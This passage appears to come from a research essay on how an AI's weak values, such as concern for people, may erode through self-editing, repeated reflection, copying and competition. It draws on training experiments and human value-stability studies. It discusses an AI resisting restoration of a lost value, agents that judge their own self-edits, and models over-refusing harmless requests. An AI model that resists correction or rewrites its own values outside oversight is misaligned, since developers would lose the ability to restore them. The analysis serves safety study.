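Developers could try to hold a value in place while the rest of the model changes, instead of testing for its loss afterwards. Liu and colleagues used 1,429 harmful prompts to find the internal features that lead a model to refuse. These made up less than 2 percent of all its features. The researchers penalised any training step that altered them. After training, the models still refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests, and their reasoning improved about as much as it had without the penalty.

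The method has limits even for refusals. When the researchers switched the features off completely in the Llama model, it still refused 48.7 percent of harmful requests, so evidently much of the behaviour had other sources. With the penalty at the strength they recommend, models also refused up to 18 percent of harmless requests. A minor value would be harder to protect, because developers would first have to know that it existed and then find enough situations that brought it out.

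Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, propose a different safeguard, in which a self-modifying agent keeps an edit only if it performs at least as well as before and people can still correct it. The second condition would not reveal the loss of a minor value, but it would preserve the developers' ability to restore that value.

The proposal offers only slight evidence that training can leave a model's accuracy intact while making later correction less effective. In a toy experiment, further training left a small classifier's accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.5 percent instead of 91.7. The same corrective lesson then improved it by 0.44 points instead of 0.50, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The proposal's requirement that the agent be unable to rewrite the test itself is more persuasive. In the household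 study, software outside the agent hid the reserved tasks and ran the final comparison, but the agent still decided whether to keep the edit.

### What people cannot do

A person who takes semaglutide can stop taking it, but she cannot live the same year both with and without it and compare the results. She also cannot test a change to her kindness on a copy of herself. If the change worked, she would judge it with her altered feelings, and might be content with a loss that would have horrified her before.

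The household agent avoids this problem for one night at a time. Its unedited parameters produce all of its reasoning until the night ends, so a version that still has the old values decides whether to keep the edit. If that version cared slightly about people and saw that the edit would remove this concern, it would have a reason to reject it.

The next night, however, the edited version is in charge, and it compares new edits with itself rather than the original, so small losses can accumulate. In the final comparison, the standard error for completed tasks was 2.1 points, and the agent treats any difference within two standard errors as chance. It would miss an edit that really lowered completion by 2 points about 85 percent of the time. Three such edits would lower completion by 6 points, a loss that a comparison with the original would detect about 80 percent of the time. Comparing with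 the original as well as with the previous night's version would therefore be a considerable improvement, at least for anything the test measures.

Undoing an edit that removed a value requires a copy of the old parameters and someone who notices the loss and wants the value back. An AI that has lost its concern for people may not want to recover it, and by Omohundro's argument it might resist anyone who tried to restore it. Developers, or an older copy of the AI that still cared about people, would have to make that decision.

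### Safer edits, but more of them

Testing protects weak values to some extent even when it doesn't measure them. It rejects edits that do widespread damage, like the one that reduced a model's accuracy to zero, and such edits would probably destroy weak values along with everything else. The household agent wrote many edits and kept only one.

But an agent that can test and undo its edits has less reason to avoid them. Salib expected AIs to hold back from improving themselves because they could not be sure what a new version would value. An AI that trusted its tests might go ahead even if they covered only its main aims.

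Suppose an AI that can't test its edits makes five a year, each with a 10 percent chance of destroying a minor value. The value's chance of surviving the year is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. An AI that can test its edits might keep one every four nights, as the household agent did, or about 90 a year. If testing cut the risk from each edit to 1 percent, the value's chance of surviving would fall to 0.99⁹⁰, or 40 percent, because the larger number of edits would outweigh the lower risk of each. If the tests also covered the minor value and cut the risk to 0.1 percent, its chance would rise to 91 percent. These risks are invented, and one kept edit in four nights is a poor guide to a yearly rate, especially since the agent found nothing to add on the last two nights.

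Such a test would take time. The final comparison in the household study took 2.3 hours of a 7.7-hour night, and an AI with only a slight concern for people might not spend that long testing for it after every edit. It could save time by storing its old versions and checking for lost values every hundred edits. If one was missing, it could go back to find the edit responsible. An old version would have to judge the results, because the latest one might no longer care about them.

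## A mind that reconsiders its values thousands of times

An AI that tests its edits carefully can still lose a minor value if it makes enough edits. People don't face this problem on the same scale because, as Herd noted, their lives are short. A person might seriously reconsider what she cares about a few dozen times in her life, while an AI might do it thousands of times. If weak human values usually last a lifetime, that may only be because nobody lives long enough to lose them.

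### How much people's values change

Psychologists often measure values by having people rate the importance of aims such as security, pleasure and the welfare of those close to them, using questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory. To see how stable a value is, researchers ask the same people again later and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank relative to everyone else, and 0 if the old ranking doesn't help predict the new one.

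Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. The participants' value priorities were highly stable, except that among women the stability of values such as tradition and security peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Three years is a short time, but *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used seven surveys of the same 1,599 people in a Dutch panel over 12 years. The average correlation between one survey and the next, usually a year or more later, was only about 0.53. If all of that change had lasted, and each change had built on the one before, the correlation between the first and last surveys would have been 0.53⁶, or about 0.02, but it was 0.44. Most of the change between neighbouring surveys must have been temporary or the result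 of careless answering. However, the people who completed all seven surveys were only about a quarter of the original panel, and their values may have been steadier than those of the rest.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested whether changes in people's survey answers last. They took 183 questions from a large American survey that had interviewed three groups of people three times each, about two years apart. If people change their minds lastingly, answers given close together should be more alike than answers given far apart. If people fluctuate around a fixed baseline, the gap between interviews shouldn't matter. The fixed baseline fitted better in 71 percent of 536 comparisons and lasting change in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. Lasting change fitted better in all three groups for only three questions,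 which were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

Lasting change is easier to find over longer periods. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, examined 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits in five countries. He found that people do change persistently, but only a little compared with the stable differences between them. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, also found mostly small changes in their own analysis of 609 survey items. They give Lersch's average as about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. (About two thirds of people are usually within one standard deviation of the average.)

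People's values seem to become more stable with age. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The average correlation between one round and the next rose from 0.69 to 0.77. In the Dutch study, the youngest generation changed most and the baby boomers least. The oldest generation was slightly less stable than the boomers, but this could be chance, or some of the oldest people may have had trouble with the questions.

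In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German surveys that lasted 18 and 26 years. They concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before. In the survey of highly educated peace activists, openness to change fell from 4.76 at about age 28 to 4.58 ten years later, on a scale from 0 to 8. By about age 46 it was back at 4.76, so a study that stopped after ten years would have recorded only the fall.

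This evidence covers very little of what an AI might go through, since no one has observed a mind reflecting for a thousand years. A later review of the field, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, counts only two publications that take a true lifespan approach, the Dutch and German ones.

The questionnaires also leave out minor values, because they cover broad aims that nearly everyone has to some degree. The closest things to weak values in the Dutch study are power and stimulation (an exciting life), which participants ranked lowest on average. Power was the least stable of the nine values, with a 12-year correlation of 0.38, but stimulation was slightly more stable than average, at 0.47. Each figure is based on a single question, so neither is very precise, and together they don't clearly show that weak values are less stable than strong ones.

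Extending the human figures to longer lives gives very different results depending on whether the changes all go in the same direction. Suppose someone changes by 0.07 standard deviations every decade. Over 50 years, that adds up to 0.35 if every change is in the same direction, or typically about 0.16 if the directions are random. Either way, the person would seem fairly stable. Over 1,000 years, the totals are 7, which would take an average person beyond nearly everyone alive today, and 0.7, which would be unremarkable.

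### Two ways the risk could behave

Call each occasion on which an agent reconsiders its values a review. If the risk of losing a certain value is p₁ at the first review, p₂ at the second and so on, and a lost value never returns, the chance that it survives n reviews is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The simplest assumption is that the risk stays the same at every review, say 0.1 percent. Alternatively, it might start at 10 percent and halve each time as the agent settles. In an intermediate case, the risk is 10 percent divided by the number of the review, so it is 5 percent at the second review and about 3.3 percent at the third. The table shows the chances of survival in all three cases.

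| Risk of loss | After 10 reviews | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 10%, halving each time | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% divided by the number of the review | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0 |

With a constant risk, the value will almost certainly disappear eventually, however small the risk is. With a halving risk, it will probably last for ever, even though the first review is a hundred times as dangerous. The third case shows that a falling risk is not always enough. If no single review is certain to remove the value, it has some chance of lasting for ever only if the risks from all future reviews add up to a finite total. In the halving case the total is 0.2. In the third case it grows without limit, but so slowly that the value still has about a 24 percent chance of surviving a million reviews.

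An AI's lifespan therefore matters much less than how its risk changes over time. If the risk falls fast enough, the total risk over a billion years is only slightly higher than the risk over the first week.

We can't tell these cases apart in humans because human lives are too short. Someone who reviewed her values once a year for 50 years, with a 0.1 percent risk of losing a given value at each review, would have a 95 percent chance of keeping it until she died. She would seem settled, and nobody could tell from her behaviour that she was bound to lose the value if she lived long enough.

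### Reasons to expect settling

An AI that reviews its values a thousand times may not face a separate risk of losing one each time. If it considers an argument against caring about humans, rejects it and remembers why, reading the same argument again should change nothing. Each review may also remove some inconsistencies for good. If each one resolves half of the remaining open questions, and the risk comes from those questions, the risk will halve each time. The AI then approaches a reflective equilibrium.

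Reflection doesn't have to end in an equilibrium. GPT-4o was still rewording its own prompt after 101 rounds, and an agent could also keep cycling through the same sets of values. Even if an agent does reach an equilibrium, the minor value may not be part of it, because the agent can settle a conflict between two values by dropping the weaker one.

A value that has survived many reviews is also more likely to be durable. Suppose half of all AIs could never be persuaded to drop their concern for humans and the other half have a 10 percent chance of dropping it at each review. For an AI picked at random, the risk at the first review is 5 percent. An AI that has kept its concern through 20 reviews has an 89 percent chance of being one of the durable ones, and its risk at the next review is only about 1 percent. The risk has fallen even though no AI has become more durable. This may partly explain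 why older people's values look settled.

Accidental damage is the easiest kind of loss to prevent. Suppose each stored copy of a binary digit has a one in a million chance of going wrong each year. If there is only one copy, the digit has about a 63 percent chance of going wrong at some point in a million years. If there are three copies, and a yearly check corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two, the digit goes wrong only if two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per year, or three in a million over the whole period. A long description of a value would need more copies, but each extra pair greatly reduces the risk, provided that the copies fail independently.

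Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman built on this in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), arguing that AI able to do people's mental work would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and to run institutions that pursued those values for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions can't do this. A charity that outlives its founder depends on staff who never shared all of the founder's aims, and each new generation brings its own. An AI institution could staff itself with exact copies of the original AI. It could also start up a stored early version to ask how the original values applied to a new problem if nobody was sure.

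Exact copying especially helps minor values, because it preserves them even if nobody knows they are there. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that lock-in would be feasible, not that an AI would choose it. Error correction also wouldn't prevent a deliberate change, since an AI that had decided to drop a value would update every copy. And any value lost before lock-in would stay lost.

### Reasons to expect continuing loss

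New situations can reopen questions that an agent had settled. An AI might decide how to treat living people, then gain the ability to make digital people and have to decide again. If it meets situations that differ in some important way from all earlier ones at a steady rate, its risk of losing a weak value may never fall towards zero.

Even a temporary change of surroundings can shift people's values. Sandal and Smith questioned 12 male astronauts before, during and after stays of about six months in orbit (*Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, 2026). Their ratings of benevolence, or concern for the people around them, fell during the mission and rose again towards the end and after landing. Their ratings of pleasure and power rose early on and later declined. The study was tiny and had no comparison group on the ground,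 but the recovery fits Vaisey and Kiley's view that people return to a baseline.

The astronauts could not edit themselves in orbit. An AI that reviewed and permanently edited its values halfway through a similar period might keep the lower level of concern. It might also have no equivalent of coming home, particularly if it was transforming the world it started in.

Copies are another source of risk. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 copies, and each separately reviews its values with a 0.1 percent risk of dropping its concern for humans. If any copy can send its edits to all the others, the concern has only a 37 percent chance of surviving one round, the same as it would have after 1,000 reviews by a single AI. If an edit instead needs the agreement of most copies, and they make mistakes independently, the chance of losing the concern is practically zero. But identical copies may not be independent,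 since an argument that persuades one could easily persuade them all. Their successors would then inherit the loss, because they have no genes to restore the value the way genes restore human drives.

Competition could wear away a value even if no AI decided to drop it. *On Evolved Values*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that people who help civilisation at the expense of their own long-term reproduction make such help rarer among their descendants. It concludes that in the long run descendants will mainly value reproduction, and that the only way to prevent this is to stop evolution. The same reasoning would apply to AIs that copy themselves. Those that spent resources on humans would grow more slowly than those that didn't, and would eventually make up a negligible part of the population.

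How much this matters depends on how much the AI gives up for the concern in each round and on the number of rounds. Suppose two AIs double their resources each round, but one first gives away 0.1 percent of what it has. It would have 37 percent as much as the other after 1,000 rounds and 0.005 percent as much after 10,000. But resources can't double 1,000 times. An AI that started with a kilogram of material would use up all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10⁵³ kilograms, after only about 176 doublings. The AI that gave away 0.1 percent each round would then still have 84 percent as much as the other. If it gave away only a millionth each round, it would have 99.98 percent as much.

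So slower growth alone poses little threat to a concern that takes few resources to act on. Delay is a more serious threat. If AIs were doubling their resources every month, one that paused for a month to spare humans would end up with half the resources of its rivals. A small disadvantage could also be decisive if the first AI to reach some goal could shut out all the others.

### Acting on a value later

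An AI can avoid most of these disadvantages by keeping the value but postponing action on it. Suppose one AI wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people and another only wants to spread as far as possible. The first has no reason to stop and create happy people along the way, because it can create far more later if it claims more galaxies now. Until then, the two can behave almost identically. The first has to carry some extra instructions, but even if these slowed its spacecraft by one part in a billion, it would arrive only 10 years late after a journey of 10 billion years. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so a slightly faster rival has limited time to benefit from its lead.

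A patient value could even gain from waiting. Suppose value A controls 99.9 percent of an AI's resources and spends a tenth of them in each round, while value B controls the other 0.1 percent and saves everything. If their resources otherwise grow at the same rate, B will have more than A after 66 rounds. This works only if A can't take B's savings, but A probably could if it were able to edit the whole system.

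An AI can't, however, postpone acting on a concern for living people in the same way. If it put off sparing them until it had finished expanding, its factories might already have made the Earth uninhabitable. It would at least have to keep them alive in the meantime or, using fewer resources, store them as uploads. Any further generosity could come later.

The value must also last until the AI acts on it. If every review carries the same 0.1 percent risk of losing the value, an AI that goes through 1,000 reviews before acting has only a 37 percent chance of still wanting to act. If the risk halves at each review, waiting adds almost no further risk after the first few reviews.

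### The first few reviews

In the halving model, more than half of the total risk comes from the first review and about 95 percent from the first four. If the first review carried no risk, a value's chance of lasting forever would rise from 0.81 to 0.90. Removing the risk from the ten-thousandth review would have no noticeable effect.

An AI could reach the end of this dangerous period quickly. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, it could do 50 years of human reflection in about 18 days. Developers who checked its values once a month might find that those values had already settled, with or without the concern for humans.

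The AI also knows least about its own mind during the early reviews, so it would have some reason to write down its first conclusions without acting on them. If it made no edits during its first ten reviews and then started afresh with what it had learned, the risk at the eleventh would be about 0.01 percent, and the total risk from then on would be about 0.02 percent. This assumes that thinking alone would lower the risk, before the AI has changed anything. If it can settle only by trying out its edits and living with the results, waiting would just postpone the dangerous reviews.
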